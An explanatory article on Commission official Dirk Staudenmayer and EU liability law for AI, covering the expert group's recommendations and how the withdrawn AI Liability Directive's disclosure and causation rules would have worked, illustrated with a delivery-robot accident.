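# Dirk Staudenmayer on EU liability rules for AI and the AI Liability Directive

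## Who is Dirk Staudenmayer, and what part did he play in EU liability rules for AI?

Dirk Staudenmayer is a lawyer and an official of the European Commission, the EU's executive body, which proposes EU laws. For more than a decade he ran the Commission's contract law unit. While in that post he also worked on who pays when an artificial intelligence (AI) system injures someone or damages their property, a question mostly outside contract law. In September 2022 the Commission proposed two directives on the subject. Directives are EU laws that member states carry over into their own law. The AI Liability Directive (AILD) would have made it easier for injured people to prove that someone's carelessness with an AI system had harmed them. The other proposal revised the Product Liability Directive (PLD), the 1985 law on defective products. The revised PLD became law in 2024, and the Commission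 withdrew the AILD in 2025.

### Career

Staudenmayer studied law in Germany and France and has worked at the Commission since 1994. He received his doctorate from the University of Bonn in 2001 with a thesis on EU competition law. These dates come from *Digitalisation of Justice* (2025), a notice from Bonn's Zentrum für Europäisches Wirtschaftsrecht (centre for European business law) announcing his lecture for 2 June 2025. The centre credits him with a substantial part in shaping European private law while he worked in the contract law unit.

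Before that he had been assistant to a Director-General, the official who heads a Commission department, and head of the unit for financial services and redress in the department for health and consumers. His biography for CERRE's *Liability rules for the age of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an online event the Brussels think tank held in March of that year, lists both posts. "Redress" means the ways in which people obtain compensation, so he was already familiar with the subject when AI came up.

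The contract law unit belongs to the Directorate-General for Justice and Consumers (DG JUST). In March 2023 Staudenmayer moved within DG JUST to head its unit for digital transition and judicial training. He still held that post in February 2026, when the European Association of Judges, in *EU conference "European Judicial Training"* (2026), pictured him at a Commission conference in Nicosia.

His present work has more to do with courts than with liability. The Bonn lecture was about the digitalisation of justice at EU level, for which the Commission now has a strategy with 14 measures. According to eucrim's *Commission Unveils Digital Justice Package 2030*, they include a common toolbox of IT and AI applications for the justice system, and a companion strategy covers the digital training of judges, prosecutors and court staff. His new unit also does some contract law. The OECD's *Hilla Staib*,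 a biography of one of the unit's policy officers, mentions a Commission recommendation on model contract terms for data sharing.

### What a head of unit decides

A Commission unit is a small team responsible for one area of policy. Its head reports to a director, who reports to the Director-General, who reports to a commissioner, the politician in charge of that portfolio. Before the Commission proposes a new law, the unit orders studies, consults the public and interest groups, compares the options in an impact assessment and writes the draft. Other departments comment on the draft, and the commissioners then decide collectively whether to adopt, change or drop it.

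After that, the unit's staff present the text to the Parliament and to the Council, where officials from the member states go through it article by article. The staff explain why provisions are worded as they are and help negotiate changes. The proposal becomes law only if the Parliament and the Council agree on the same wording.

A head of unit can therefore strongly influence the legal technique of a proposal but has no vote on whether it goes ahead. The AILD was the Commission's proposal, and calling it Staudenmayer's would overstate his role even if he had written all of it.

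The public evidence of what he did write is modest. The clearest piece is a conference biography. The Czech Academy of Sciences, in its programme *Autonomous Vehicles and AI*, introduced him as "involved in drafting European legislation on AI liability". He was then still head of the contract law unit, and the title of his talk was "Ongoing Commission work on AI liability: what are the issues?" The CERRE event of March 2021 fits the same picture. It dealt with gaps in the existing rules on non-contractual liability for AI, and the other speakers included a lawyer from the European consumer organisation BEUC, a Vodafone policy manager and Google's head of legal for Switzerland and Austria. Officials drafting a law on this subject would have wanted to hear from all of them. (Contacts of this kind should be traceable to some extent: as the European Commission's *Justice and Consumers* explains,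 managers in the department publish information on their meetings with interest representatives, along with the minutes.)

Neither biography names a particular proposal, but "legislation on AI liability" most naturally means the AILD, since it was the only one of the two proposals confined to AI. The revised PLD covers products of every kind, and nothing in the biographies from Prague, Brussels or Bonn connects him with it. His department's remit doesn't settle the question, because DG JUST is responsible for both justice and consumer rights, and either proposal could fall under those headings. Crediting him with the revised PLD would require further evidence.

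Staudenmayer left the contract law unit about five months after the Commission published the proposals, before most of the negotiation took place. It is unclear how much of the negotiation he handled.

### From digital contracts to liability

Staudenmayer, a contract lawyer, came to drafting rules about injuries through his work on the digital economy. His unit had spent years on what consumers can claim when a digital product goes wrong.

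That work followed the failure of the Common European Sales Law, which the Commission proposed in 2011 as an optional set of rules that a trader and a buyer could choose in place of national law. In 2015 the Commission proposed two narrower directives, which the EU adopted in 2019. One covers contracts for digital content and digital services, such as apps, streaming and cloud storage. The other covers the sale of goods, including goods with software in them, such as smart watches. Staudenmayer headed the unit from 2013 at the latest, so both laws were proposed and adopted during his time there.

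Both directives had to address a problem that also arises with AI. A buyer who believes that an app was faulty from the start often cannot prove it, because the evidence is in the code. For content supplied once, such as a downloaded program, the digital content directive therefore shifts the burden of proof to the trader. If a fault appears within a year, the trader must prove that the content was in order when it was supplied. In return, the buyer must cooperate, within reason, so that the trader can check whether the buyer's own device caused the fault. The directive on goods contains a similar one-year rule.

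However, these rights apply only between the buyer and the seller, so they do not help a passer-by whom the product hurts. Even for the buyer, both directives leave claims for damages largely to national law.

Staudenmayer published on these subjects while he worked on them, mostly through the Münster Colloquia, a conference and book series on EU law and the digital economy. The meetings bring together academics, practising lawyers, policy makers and stakeholder representatives, according to the University of Münster's *Münster Colloquia on EU Law and the Digital Economy*. He was an honorary professor at the university, and the editors' biographies for Lohsse, Schulze and Staudenmayer's *Smart Products* (2022) still list him as one. His co-editors, Sebastian Lohsse and Reiner Schulze, are both Münster law professors. The three editors' joint writing on liability is personal opinion and does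 not bind the Commission.

Staudenmayer has worked on liability alongside contracts and data. The volumes listed in the University of Münster's conference programme (2025) include books on trading data (2017), liability (2019 and 2023), personal data as a form of payment (2020), smart products (2022), the Data Act (2024) and contracting by AI (2025). In their introduction to the Data Act volume, Lohsse, Schulze and Staudenmayer treat the right to data access and use as "the central question of the data economy", and contracts as the tools for sharing data.

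He wrote a chapter under his own name, "Towards a European Private Law of the Digital Economy? – Trends", in Janssen and Schulte-Nölke (2019), a volume in honour of Schulze. Two other chapters in the book are about product liability, one of them in connection with machine learning. By then private lawyers were already discussing harm from software alongside digital contracts.

### Three kinds of liability

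Suppose a supermarket's self-steering delivery robot runs into a pedestrian on the pavement and breaks her wrist. She has no contract with the supermarket or with anyone who built the robot, so her claim falls under non-contractual liability, also called tort law. The supermarket is the operator because it runs the AI system, and the company that made the robot is the producer.

She can bring a fault-based claim against the supermarket. She has to prove that she suffered harm, that the supermarket intentionally or negligently broke a duty of care, and that this breach caused the harm. For example, it may have ignored a software update or sent the robot out on ice against the manufacturer's instructions. If the supermarket did everything a careful operator would have done, this claim fails, however bad the injury. The details depend on national law and differ between member states.

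Strict liability does not depend on fault. In Germany, for example, the keeper of a car is liable for injuries the car causes in operation, even if nobody drove badly. The usual justification is that people who create a danger for their own benefit should also pay for the harm it causes. If such a rule covered delivery robots, the pedestrian would only need to show that the robot had injured her. Most countries limit strict liability to particular dangers, such as cars and some animals, but French law also has a broad rule on harm caused by things in a person's keeping. Whether she could use strict liability against the supermarket would therefore depend a good deal on the country where the robot hit her.

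She can also claim against the manufacturer. EU product liability law, which dates from 1985, does not require her to show that the manufacturer was careless. She must prove that she was harmed, that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the harm. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Lawyers often call this a form of strict liability. The term is correct in that she need not prove fault, but it can mislead, because proving a defect in a complicated machine may be as hard as proving negligence. The 1985 directive also let the manufacturer escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market, or that the scientific knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

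In each of these claims, the injured person initially bears the burden of proof. She loses on any fact she had to prove if the judge remains unsure about it. Legislators can ease this burden without changing who is liable. A rebuttable presumption lets the court take a fact as true unless the other side disproves it, and a disclosure rule lets the court order a party to hand over documents or data.

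### Why proof is harder with AI

If a bicycle courier had hit the same pedestrian, she would have known whom to sue and what to accuse him of. Witnesses might have seen him looking at his phone, and her lawyer could have questioned him in court.

Nobody was steering the robot when it hit the pedestrian. Its software set its path using patterns learned from training data, and no programmer wrote an instruction to turn into her. Any fault by the supermarket happened earlier, for example in the missed update. The pedestrian therefore has to prove two causal links. She can easily show that the turn broke her wrist. But she must also show that the missed update led to the turn, which requires knowing what an updated robot would have done in the same place.

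Examining the system may not give her the answer. A modern AI model can contain millions or billions of numerical values adjusted during training, and even its developers may be unable to tell which of them produced a given movement. An expert could run tests, but only with access to the software and the records of the journey, and the fee might exceed the compensation for a broken wrist.

The number of companies involved is another difficulty. One firm may have assembled the robot, another supplied the camera, a third trained the software that recognises people, and a fourth provided the maps. Each can blame the others. Every part may also have worked as its maker intended, and the accident may have come from the combination. If the robot was updated after the sale, the manufacturer may argue under the 1985 rules that the defect arose only later.

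Unlike a courier, a robot records its speed and camera footage, which can be better evidence than a witness's memory. But the supermarket or the manufacturer holds these data. National courts already have ways of helping a claimant. German judges, for example, may infer fault from a typical course of events, as when one car drives into the back of another. That inference depends on common experience of how such accidents happen, and there may be little such experience with a new kind of AI system.

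The Commission's stated aim in the AILD was to give people harmed by AI systems the same level of protection as people harmed by other technologies, as Madiega (2023) explains in *Artificial intelligence liability directive*, a briefing for the European Parliament's research service. The pedestrian would then be no worse off in court against the robot's operator than against the courier. The Commission pursued this mainly through the rules of proof, with a presumption about causation and court-ordered disclosure for high-risk AI systems, which carry the main safety duties under the EU's AI Act. Hacker (2022), in *The European AI Liability Directives*, calls the liability proposals and the AI Act "inherently intertwined". A claimant who has to show that someone broke a duty of care needs to know what the duties were, and for AI systems many of them would come from that Act.

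## What did he argue about AI liability before the 2022 proposals?

In these years, Staudenmayer set out his views on AI liability most fully in a text he wrote with two co-authors. In April 2018 he, Lohsse and Schulze held a two-day colloquium in Münster on harm from robots and the Internet of Things (IoT), the network of everyday objects that exchange data online. According to the programme, the University of Münster's *Liability for Robotics and in the Internet of Things* (2018), he gave an opening talk on the discussions at EU level and moderated the closing panel. The panellists included Mady Delvaux-Stehres, who had steered a resolution on robotics through the European Parliament the year before.

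The papers became a book, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and the Internet of Things*, and Lohsse, Schulze and Staudenmayer (2019) wrote its 13-page introduction. They marked it as personal opinion and did not sign separate parts, so the argument belongs to all three.

### Certainty for firms, trust among users

The introduction begins with the example of a farm pump that once ran on muscle power, then on electricity, and now connects to the cloud, where AI determines which plants to water and when water is cheapest. Lohsse and colleagues argue that such products are difficult for liability law because self-learning systems are unpredictable and the cause of damage is hard to trace in a network of many suppliers.

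Their case for acting is largely economic. Businesses will hesitate to invest unless they know which liability risks they run and how far to insure against them, and users will not accept the technology unless they know they will get fair and fast compensation after an accident. The Commission had been calling legal certainty essential for the IoT since 2015.

The part about users is plausible, but the three editors cite no survey or sales data showing that liability rules affect what people buy. One of their own examples is some evidence against it. Amazon's Echo Dot, a loudspeaker with a voice assistant, was the best-selling product on Amazon.com over Christmas 2017, when the law on AI liability was as unsettled as they describe. But a loudspeaker can do little physical harm, and buyers may be more careful about choosing a self-driving car.

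The editors used the Echo Dot differently, to show why the EU should make the rules. They expected smart products to make up a growing share of cross-border trade, and thought different national liability laws would hinder that trade. They thought a worldwide treaty would be best in principle but was unrealistic while China planned to lead the world in AI by 2030 and the US government saw only a minimal role for itself as a regulator.

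The editors also point to political demand. The Parliament's 2017 resolution asked the Commission for a legislative proposal, and in October 2017 the European Council, where the heads of state and government meet, invited the Commission to put forward a European approach to AI. They give particular weight to the European Council's request, citing a 1999 book on European summits that Staudenmayer co-wrote.

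### Producer or operator

The editors then ask who should pay, starting with the producer. The 1985 PLD defines products as "movables", a word that fits physical goods better than software. Lohsse and colleagues leave open whether a programmer is liable as a producer when a mistake in the code makes a connected device injure someone, and they raise the same doubt about data. They write that if courts could not interpret the old definition broadly enough, the legislator would have to consider developing product liability for the digital age.

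But the editors doubt that producer liability is enough, because many of the risks depend on how, and how much, people use an AI system and have little to do with a defect. If the supermarket in the earlier example sends its delivery robot through a packed shopping street every noon, the robot may be as safe as anyone can expect of such a machine and still knock somebody over sooner or later. Product liability would then give the injured person nothing. They therefore favour adding strict liability for the operator or user.

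The editors cite the 19th century, when sparks from steam trains threatened fields and forests and legislators responded with strict liability. Legislators later did the same for cars, aircraft and nuclear power stations. The editors write that, in principle, the rules for a vehicle with a driver should also apply to one without.

The editors describe as "highly doubtful" the argument that it is unfair to make operators pay for what a self-learning system does when even they cannot predict it. By continuing to run the system, the operator has created the increased risk, and also gets the benefit. Unpredictability is a good defence against an accusation of carelessness, but strict liability does not require carelessness.

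This answer works well for the supermarket but less well for a family with a robot lawnmower whose manufacturer changes the software overnight. The editors themselves note that the risk varies as a system learns with the help of external AI and draws on outside services, such as those for traffic and weather. The operator may control none of this. Their reasoning shows that someone besides the maker of a defective device should sometimes pay, but it does not fully establish that the device's user should.

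Differences in national law also weaken the comparison with cars. The editors say that strict liability for ordinary vehicles is generally regarded as necessary, and they refer to German and Austrian law for detail, but practice elsewhere in the EU was more varied. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies' *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019) gives Malta as an example of a country where liability for traffic accidents is generally based on fault, and Poland as one where liability for collisions is. Italy's special traffic rules apply only if a driver is involved.

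### What a strict liability rule would have to settle

An EU rule on operators could be a single general clause or a set of rules for particular sectors, and Lohsse and colleagues see a trade-off between the two. A general clause would cover new risks without a new law each time. But it would have to describe the special danger that justifies strict liability, and a loose description could cover every use of AI in a smartphone. Sector rules could build on existing law for road traffic or medical products and would be easier to predict, but they would always lag behind the technology because legislators need time to study a risk and agree on a response.

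The next difficulty is what the injured person would have to prove. The law could require proof of a defect or a wrongful act, or treat the damage alone as enough. It could also allow a defence for operators who did everything possible, such as meeting all safety standards and installing every update. The editors ask what the benchmark for such a defence would be when a system develops bad behaviour that nobody could foresee at the time of sale.

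They also discuss whether a liability rule should cover only death and injury or extend to property and purely financial loss, and whether it should protect companies as well as individuals. A threshold would exclude small claims and a cap would limit large ones, which would make the risk easier to insure. They write that strict liability for mobile autonomous systems "will probably not survive" without adequate insurance, voluntary or compulsory. But they do not want to discourage producers from selling smart products or users from buying them, and they do not say where the balance should lie.

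### Two conclusions that pull in different directions

In the introduction, the editors call it "far from sure" that strict liability is the right tool for AI at all. A few pages later, though, they treat it as a "finding" that product liability is not enough without strict liability of the user or operator. They conclude that "a careful readjustment of traditional concepts of liability will probably be sufficient", by which they mean fault liability, strict liability in certain sectors, product liability, liability for the acts of others, compulsory insurance and compensation funds. None would be enough alone, so they recommend a "multi-layered sector-specific approach" that combines them.

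These positions are compatible in principle. Strict liability is itself a traditional concept, so extending it to the operators of delivery robots could count as readjustment. It would be a large step for the EU, however, because strict liability had developed mainly in national law and international agreements. The editors admit that a European rule on operators would be new ground for EU legislation. A finance minister might therefore see a major transfer of power to the EU in a measure that a lawyer might consider a modest adjustment of familiar ideas.

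The conclusion Staudenmayer and his co-authors reached was also loose enough to support quite different laws. A legislator could read it as a case for strict operator liability in a few dangerous sectors, or for keeping operators under fault-based liability and only making fault easier to prove, which is roughly what the Commission chose in 2022.

### Other views at the colloquium

Gerhard Wagner, a law professor at Humboldt University in Berlin, spoke first after the introductory session and focused on the manufacturer. *Robot Liability* (Wagner, 2018), a short version of his paper, discusses the proposal to give robots legal personality, so that the robot would owe the compensation. He thinks such "ePersons" could be useful if hardware and software increasingly came from separate firms. A victim could then claim in one place, and the robot's insurer would have to recover the money from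 whoever was responsible. He advises lawmakers to focus on product liability until hardware and software are supplied separately on a large scale. Legal personality would shift the cost of accidents to users, even though manufacturers design the algorithms.

Wagner directed this concern about incentives at ePersons, but it also applies to operator liability. The supermarket can choose quieter streets for its robot but can't rewrite the code that steers it. If the operator pays for every accident, the accidents will cost the manufacturer money only when operators sue to recover what they paid, demand a lower price or buy another brand. The editors recognized this problem and wrote that legislators would have to decide who ultimately bears the cost.

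Jean-Sébastien Borghetti, of Université Paris II Panthéon-Assas, addressed the other half of the problem, what counts as a defect. He gave a talk on whether defectiveness was an appropriate notion for damage associated with AI, and his chapter in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and the Internet of Things* discusses several possible tests. A court might compare what the algorithm did with what a reasonable person, or another algorithm, would have done in the same situation. It might also compare the overall results of the two algorithms. A self-driving car could cause a crash that any human driver would have avoided and still cause far fewer crashes in total. It would then be defective on the first test but perhaps not on the last. An injured person has more need of a claim against the operator when a defect is harder to prove.

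Ernst Karner, of the University of Vienna, devoted a section of his chapter to "the need for a general rule for risk-based liability". The editors preferred to proceed sector by sector.

### The Commission's expert group

The Commission was also studying the same questions. In March 2018, a month before the colloquium, it set up an Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies with two branches, called formations. One was to help the Commission interpret the PLD and judge whether the directive needed revision. The other, the New Technologies formation, was to examine liability law as a whole.

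Less than two weeks after the colloquium, European Commission staff published *Liability for emerging digital technologies* (2018) to give the group a starting point. They offered a "first mapping" of the problems and made no political commitment. Their tone was calmer than the editors', and they described the existing liability framework as stable and favourable to investment, and the new products as not inherently less safe than traditional ones. But they also thought it necessary to check whether the rules still gave victims a fair remedy and businesses enough certainty.

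The New Technologies formation met ten times between June 2018 and May 2019. Staudenmayer was not one of its 16 members, and it is unclear how much he had to do with running it. Its report gives the experts' views, not the Commission's. Four of the members (Georg Borges, Karner, Bernhard Koch and Gerald Spindler) had also written chapters for the Münster volume, so some agreement between the report and the book is unsurprising and does not independently confirm the book's ideas.

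The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies found that national laws already gave victims at least basic protection, but that features of the new technologies could make compensation hard to get in cases that deserved it. Like the editors, its members rejected any single solution. They were much more definite about what to change:

- Operators should be strictly liable for technology that can typically cause significant harm and that they run in non-private places. AI-driven robots in public spaces are one of the examples. Several people may qualify as operator, such as the user who decides to switch the system on (the "frontend" operator) and the company that keeps defining its features and supports it remotely (the "backend" operator). Liability should then fall on whichever has more control over the risk.
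- Producers should be liable for defects in digital as well as physical products, including defects that arise after the sale, as long as the producer still controls the updates. They should not escape by arguing that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time.
- Other operators should remain under fault-based liability, with duties to choose a suitable system, monitor it and maintain it.
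- A person who uses a machine in place of a human helper should answer for it as for the helper. If national law makes the supermarket pay for a courier's mistakes, it should also have to pay for the robot's.

The division between frontend and backend operators partly solves the lawnmower problem. If the manufacturer constantly changes how the machine behaves, it may have more control than the family. But control is often a matter of degree, and an injured person may not know who has more of it. When both have similar control, she could face a dispute about who the operator is before she can deal with the accident itself.

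The group also made detailed recommendations on proof. The victim should generally still have to prove what caused the harm, but courts could ease that burden after weighing factors such as how likely it was that the technology contributed and how far anyone could trace its workings afterwards. Where proving fault would be disproportionately difficult or expensive, the defendant should have to disprove it. Producers should, where appropriate, build in a way to record what the machine does. If the record is missing or the victim cannot get reasonable access to it, a rebuttable presumption should cover whatever it would have helped to prove. Anyone who has broken a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage should bear the burden of proof.

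The experts saw a case for compulsory insurance where harm is frequent or severe and operators are unlikely to be able to pay. But they cautioned that insurers may refuse to cover a risk they have no experience of, and a legal duty to insure would then keep the technology off the market. They saw no need to give AI systems legal personality as "ePersons", since existing people or companies can and should answer for the harm.

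### What the Commission and the Parliament did with it

The European Commission had promised its own report on safety and liability for mid-2019 and published it in February 2020. It took up much of the experts' analysis but, rather than endorse their main recommendation, asked for views on whether strict liability was needed for AI applications with a "specific risk profile", meaning those that expose the public to serious harm. Its examples included fully autonomous vehicles, drones and package delivery robots. It also asked whether to combine strict liability with compulsory insurance, as for cars.

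The European Commission was considering changing the burden of proof on causation and fault for all other AI applications, which it expected to be the large majority. It was therefore already considering two separate approaches more than two years before it proposed the AILD. In 2019, the editors had mentioned the burden of proof only as one of many open questions.

The February report also discussed the PLD in more detail than the introduction did. The Commission wrote that software that steers a physical product could count as part of it, but that some stand-alone software was harder to classify and the definition of a product could be clarified. It also saw a problem with updates, because a court might find an injured person partly at fault for not installing a safety update and reduce what the producer had to pay.

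The Parliament went further on 20 October 2020, when it called for an "EU Regulation on Liability for the Operation of Artificial Intelligence-Systems". A regulation, unlike a directive, applies in every member state without national legislation. Operators of high-risk AI systems would be strictly liable, and operators of other AI systems would be liable for fault. The Parliament also adopted the idea of a backend operator. Its proposed regulation was later the subject of a Münster volume, *Liability for AI* (2023).

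Wagner (2021), in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, criticised all three elements. He argued that the concept of a backend operator creates needless friction with the PLD. In the lawnmower example, the company that supplies the updates may already be liable as the producer. He also thought that strict liability for high-risk AI would cut into member states' existing strict liability rules, and that the fault rule for ordinary AI would force some of them to withdraw more generous protection. France, which has broad liability for things in a person's keeping, is a likely example. Wagner's last point is a serious objection to a fully uniform EU rule, since a measure meant to help victims could leave some of them worse off. A directive that allowed member states to keep stricter rules would avoid this problem.

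### Smart products

Staudenmayer again gave the opening talk and moderated the panel at an online Münster colloquium on 10 and 11 June 2021, according to the programme from Lohsse and colleagues. The colloquium led to the 2022 volume *Smart Products*. The panellists included Axel Voss, who had steered the 2020 resolution through the Parliament. Three of the papers were about non-contractual liability: Wagner on whether software is a product, Borges on products that keep learning, and Teresa Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell on products that depend on a network of devices and services.

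Staudenmayer again wrote the introduction with Lohsse and Schulze. In it, they define smart products broadly, as movable objects that contain or connect to digital content or services, so a watch, a door lock or a car can qualify. They expect tort law to matter more as these products become able to act autonomously. Their text has separate parts on the multiplicity of actors, user liability and product liability, and then turns to devices that conclude contracts by themselves.

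The volume's main addition to the earlier argument is about updates. The two 2019 directives on digital contracts oblige sellers to supply the updates that keep a smart product in order, and Lohsse and colleagues note that this can require a seller to monitor the technology long after the sale. They find several weaknesses, including that a buyer can waive the right to updates by ticking a box when concluding the contract. The seller is also not liable for a fault that results solely from a missing update if the buyer was told about the update and did not install it within a reasonable time.

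Damages are another gap. The Commission's 2015 proposal on digital content included a basic rule on damages, but it was dropped during the negotiations, and the three authors describe harmonised damages as a matter for future EU legislation. They consider damages especially important here because the usual remedies often help little. A buyer who can't get an update for a smart lock may find no comparable product to replace it, and a price reduction will not make the lock secure.

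Lohsse and colleagues also suspect that the law places the duty to provide updates on the wrong party. A shop that sells a smart lock usually cannot write a security patch for it. Often only the manufacturer can, and the buyer may have no contract with the manufacturer. They therefore ask whether consumers should be able to claim directly against such third parties, both for the update and for any harm caused by not receiving it.

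## How was the AI Liability Directive meant to work, and how was it defended?

The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive*, proposed on 28 September 2022, dealt only with how an injured person proves a fault-based claim. It left out the strict liability for operators that Staudenmayer and his co-editors had favoured in 2019. Most of its substance is in two of its nine articles. Article 3 lets courts order companies to disclose evidence, and Article 4 sets out when courts are to presume part of the causal chain between a defendant's fault and the victim's injury.

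National law would have decided everything else, including what counts as fault, which kinds of harm qualify for compensation and how sure a judge must be. Because the AILD was a minimum harmonisation directive, member states could have kept or introduced rules that help victims more. The directive would have protected companies as well as individuals and covered any harm that national law recognises, such as discrimination by a recruitment system. Insurers that had already paid the victim and organisations suing on behalf of a group could have relied on the same rules.

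The AILD did not apply where an AI system merely advised a person who then made the decision. If a doctor reads an AI recommendation and chooses the wrong treatment, the harm can be traced to a human act, and the Commission saw no special difficulty in proving that. Kullas and Harta (2024), in *KI-Haftung*, an analysis for the Freiburg think tank cep, find this reasonable up to a point but note that people sometimes trust AI recommendations too much. They cite a December 2023 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice treated an automated credit score as a decision in itself because banks relied on it heavily. By the same reasoning, an AI company could not escape the AILD just by telling customers to treat the output as information.

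### Article 3: getting hold of the evidence

Article 3 covers only high-risk AI systems, as the AI Act defines them. A court can order disclosure from the provider (the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name), from anyone who has taken on a provider's duties, and from the user (the operator). The AI Act requires these companies to document or record how the system works, but gives injured people no right to see the records. The original proposal referred to the draft AI Act. European Commission staff later adapted it to the final Act, and the Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2024) is that adapted version.

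Before suing, an injured person can ask a court to order a company to disclose evidence, which may help her find out whom to sue. She must first have asked the company for the evidence and been refused, and she must give the court enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. Once she has sued, she can also obtain evidence from companies that are not defendants, but only after making all proportionate attempts to get it from the defendant.

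The court may order only the disclosure that is necessary and proportionate for the claim, and it must weigh the company's interest in protecting its trade secrets. If it orders a secret disclosed, it can limit who sees the documents or attends the hearing. Schoppmann (2024), in *Die KI-Haftungsrichtlinie und das deutsche Recht*, discusses the fear that firms might stage lawsuits through front men to spy on competitors. He thinks German law already offers some protection, because the loser pays the winner's legal costs and patent courts can let a third party sworn to secrecy examine the documents in place of the opponent.

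If a defendant disobeys the order, the court presumes the breach of duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove, though the defendant can rebut this. The presumption applies only to a defendant in a claim, so a company that refuses an informal request before any lawsuit does not trigger it.

Article 3 has a small drafting gap. A person who has not yet sued can ask for evidence to be disclosed, but only someone who has already sued can ask the court to have it preserved. A delivery company whose cameras overwrite their footage every month could erase the best evidence while the victim was still deciding whether to sue.

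### Article 4: linking the fault to the accident

Article 4 lets the court presume the link between the defendant's fault and the AI system's output or failure to produce an output. The claimant must still prove the link between the output and the harm.

The presumption has three conditions:

- The claimant has proved the defendant's fault, or the court has presumed it under Article 3. The fault must consist in breaking a duty directly intended to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.
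- It is reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that the fault influenced the output.
- The claimant has proved that the output caused the damage.

A company that failed to register its system with an authority may have violated the law, but that would not make it liable for a broken wrist. Registration is not directly intended to prevent such injuries, and failing to register is unlikely to have changed how a robot steers.

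For high-risk systems, Article 4 ties fault to the AI Act. A claimant suing the provider must show that it failed to meet one of the Act's requirements on training data quality, transparency, human oversight, or accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, or that it did not immediately correct or withdraw a non-compliant system. No other breach counts against the provider. The court must also consider how the provider managed the risks. A claimant suing a user need only prove that the user did not follow the instructions for use, did not monitor or suspend the system when it should have, or gave it irrelevant data. A user may also be at fault for breaching other duties under EU or national law.

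Even when the three conditions hold, a court cannot apply the presumption to a high-risk system if the defendant shows that the claimant can reasonably get the evidence and expertise to prove the link. For other AI systems, the presumption applies only if the court considers it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove the link. Private users have even more protection. For example, a family that only switches on its robot lawnmower does not face the presumption, but it might if it ignored the instructions about where to run it.

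### The delivery robot in court

In the earlier example, a supermarket's delivery robot broke a pedestrian's wrist. Suppose that the manufacturer's instructions restrict the robot to wide pavements, and that the supermarket sent it down a narrow lane to save time. The pedestrian knows only that the robot turned and hit her.

Without the AILD, her access to the instructions and the journey records depends on national procedure. If she discovers that the robot should not have been in the lane, she must still prove that this caused it to turn. The supermarket could reply that a camera fault would have made it turn even on a wide pavement. A judge might find a way to help her under existing national rules, but neither side could predict whether that would happen.

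Under the AILD, assuming the robot is a high-risk system, she first asks the supermarket for the records. When it refuses, she goes to court with her medical report and a witness statement. The court orders the supermarket to produce the log of that journey and the relevant pages of the instructions, but probably not the route-planning software, since she can prove the breach without it. She proves fault with the log, which shows that the robot was in the lane.

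The court then considers whether the breach is likely to have influenced the turn. The European Commission gives a very similar example, in which an operator breaks a duty to limit the area where the system runs and the damage happens outside that area. The court therefore presumes a causal link between the breach and the turn, and the pedestrian only has to prove that the turn broke her wrist.

| What has to be established | Without the AILD | High-risk robot | Other robot |
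|---|---|---|---|
| The supermarket broke a duty | She proves it, with whatever disclosure national law allows | She proves it with court-ordered evidence, or the court presumes it if the supermarket disobeys the order | She proves it, with whatever disclosure national law allows |
| The breach led to the turn | She proves it | The court presumes it if it is reasonably likely, unless she can reasonably prove it herself | The court presumes it if it is reasonably likely and too difficult for her to prove |
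| The turn broke her wrist | She proves it | She proves it | She proves it |

The supermarket can still win by showing that its fault could not have caused the accident. For example, tests might show that the robot makes the same turn on a wide pavement. The supermarket can also argue that the presumption should not apply because the evidence and expertise the pedestrian needs to prove the link herself are "reasonably accessible". The Commission hoped that this exception would encourage companies to keep good records and disclose them. But a supermarket could also hand over thousands of lines of data and then claim that she no longer needs the presumption. Courts would have to decide whether expertise is "reasonably accessible" when the expert costs more than the claim is worth.

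### Why the Commission chose a staged approach

The Commission compared three options and chose to ease the burden of proof first and reconsider strict liability and insurance later. The other two were to ease the burden of proof alone, or to ease it and also introduce strict liability, with compulsory insurance, for AI uses with a particular risk profile. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the Commission's impact assessments, gave a positive opinion with comments in April 2022.

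Article 5 scheduled the review for five years after the deadline for member states to carry the AILD into national law. They would have had two years to do that, so the review could have come as late as seven years after the directive entered into force. A monitoring programme would have collected data on incidents in the meantime.

In the memorandum accompanying the proposal, the European Commission calls rebuttable presumptions the "least interventionist tool". It rejected a full reversal of the burden of proof because greater liability risks might discourage companies from developing and using AI. It postponed strict liability partly because national traditions differ. The other reason was that the products that might justify it were not yet widely available, namely those that could endanger the life, health or property of the general public.

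Most of the 233 respondents to the Commission's public consultation wanted to go further than the directive. According to the Commission, every group except larger businesses preferred a regime that combined easier proof with strict liability for certain AI technologies. Most businesses considered strict liability disproportionate.

The economic case for the directive drew on a 2020 survey of European companies. Among those that planned to adopt AI but had not yet done so, liability was the most relevant external obstacle, cited by 43%. A study for the Commission estimated that harmonised liability rules would raise the production value of the relevant cross-border trade by 5 to 7%. The Commission put the gain at roughly €500 million to €1.1 billion in additional market value in 2025.

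The survey shows that companies worried about liability, but not that they would worry less if victims could sue more easily. The projected gains come mainly from greater legal certainty and fewer differences between national laws. Yet the AILD left national definitions of fault in place and allowed stricter national rules, so many of those differences would have remained. Kullas and Harta doubt that rules on disclosure and proof would do much for the internal market, since such rules do not affect whether a company can sell an AI product in another country. The Commission's best reply is that several governments were already planning their own rules. It cites the AI strategies of Czechia, Italy, Malta, Poland and Portugal, and an early EU law might have kept their laws from diverging further.

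The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) acknowledges that the evidence was also limited because the problems had not yet arisen in any court case. Most of the AI systems concerned were not on the market. The Commission was legislating before the harm occurred, which gave companies time to prepare but made it hard to say how many victims would need the new rules.

Its staff also wrote that simple rule-based software causes no special difficulties of proof and that existing law could deal with it. The AILD nevertheless adopted the draft AI Act's broad definition of AI, which included logic-based systems. Schoppmann notes that almost any complex computer program could fall under it. The exceptions in Article 4 would have reduced the practical effect of this broad definition, since a claimant needs a presumption less when an expert can read the code.

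### Staudenmayer's presentation and the 2019 argument

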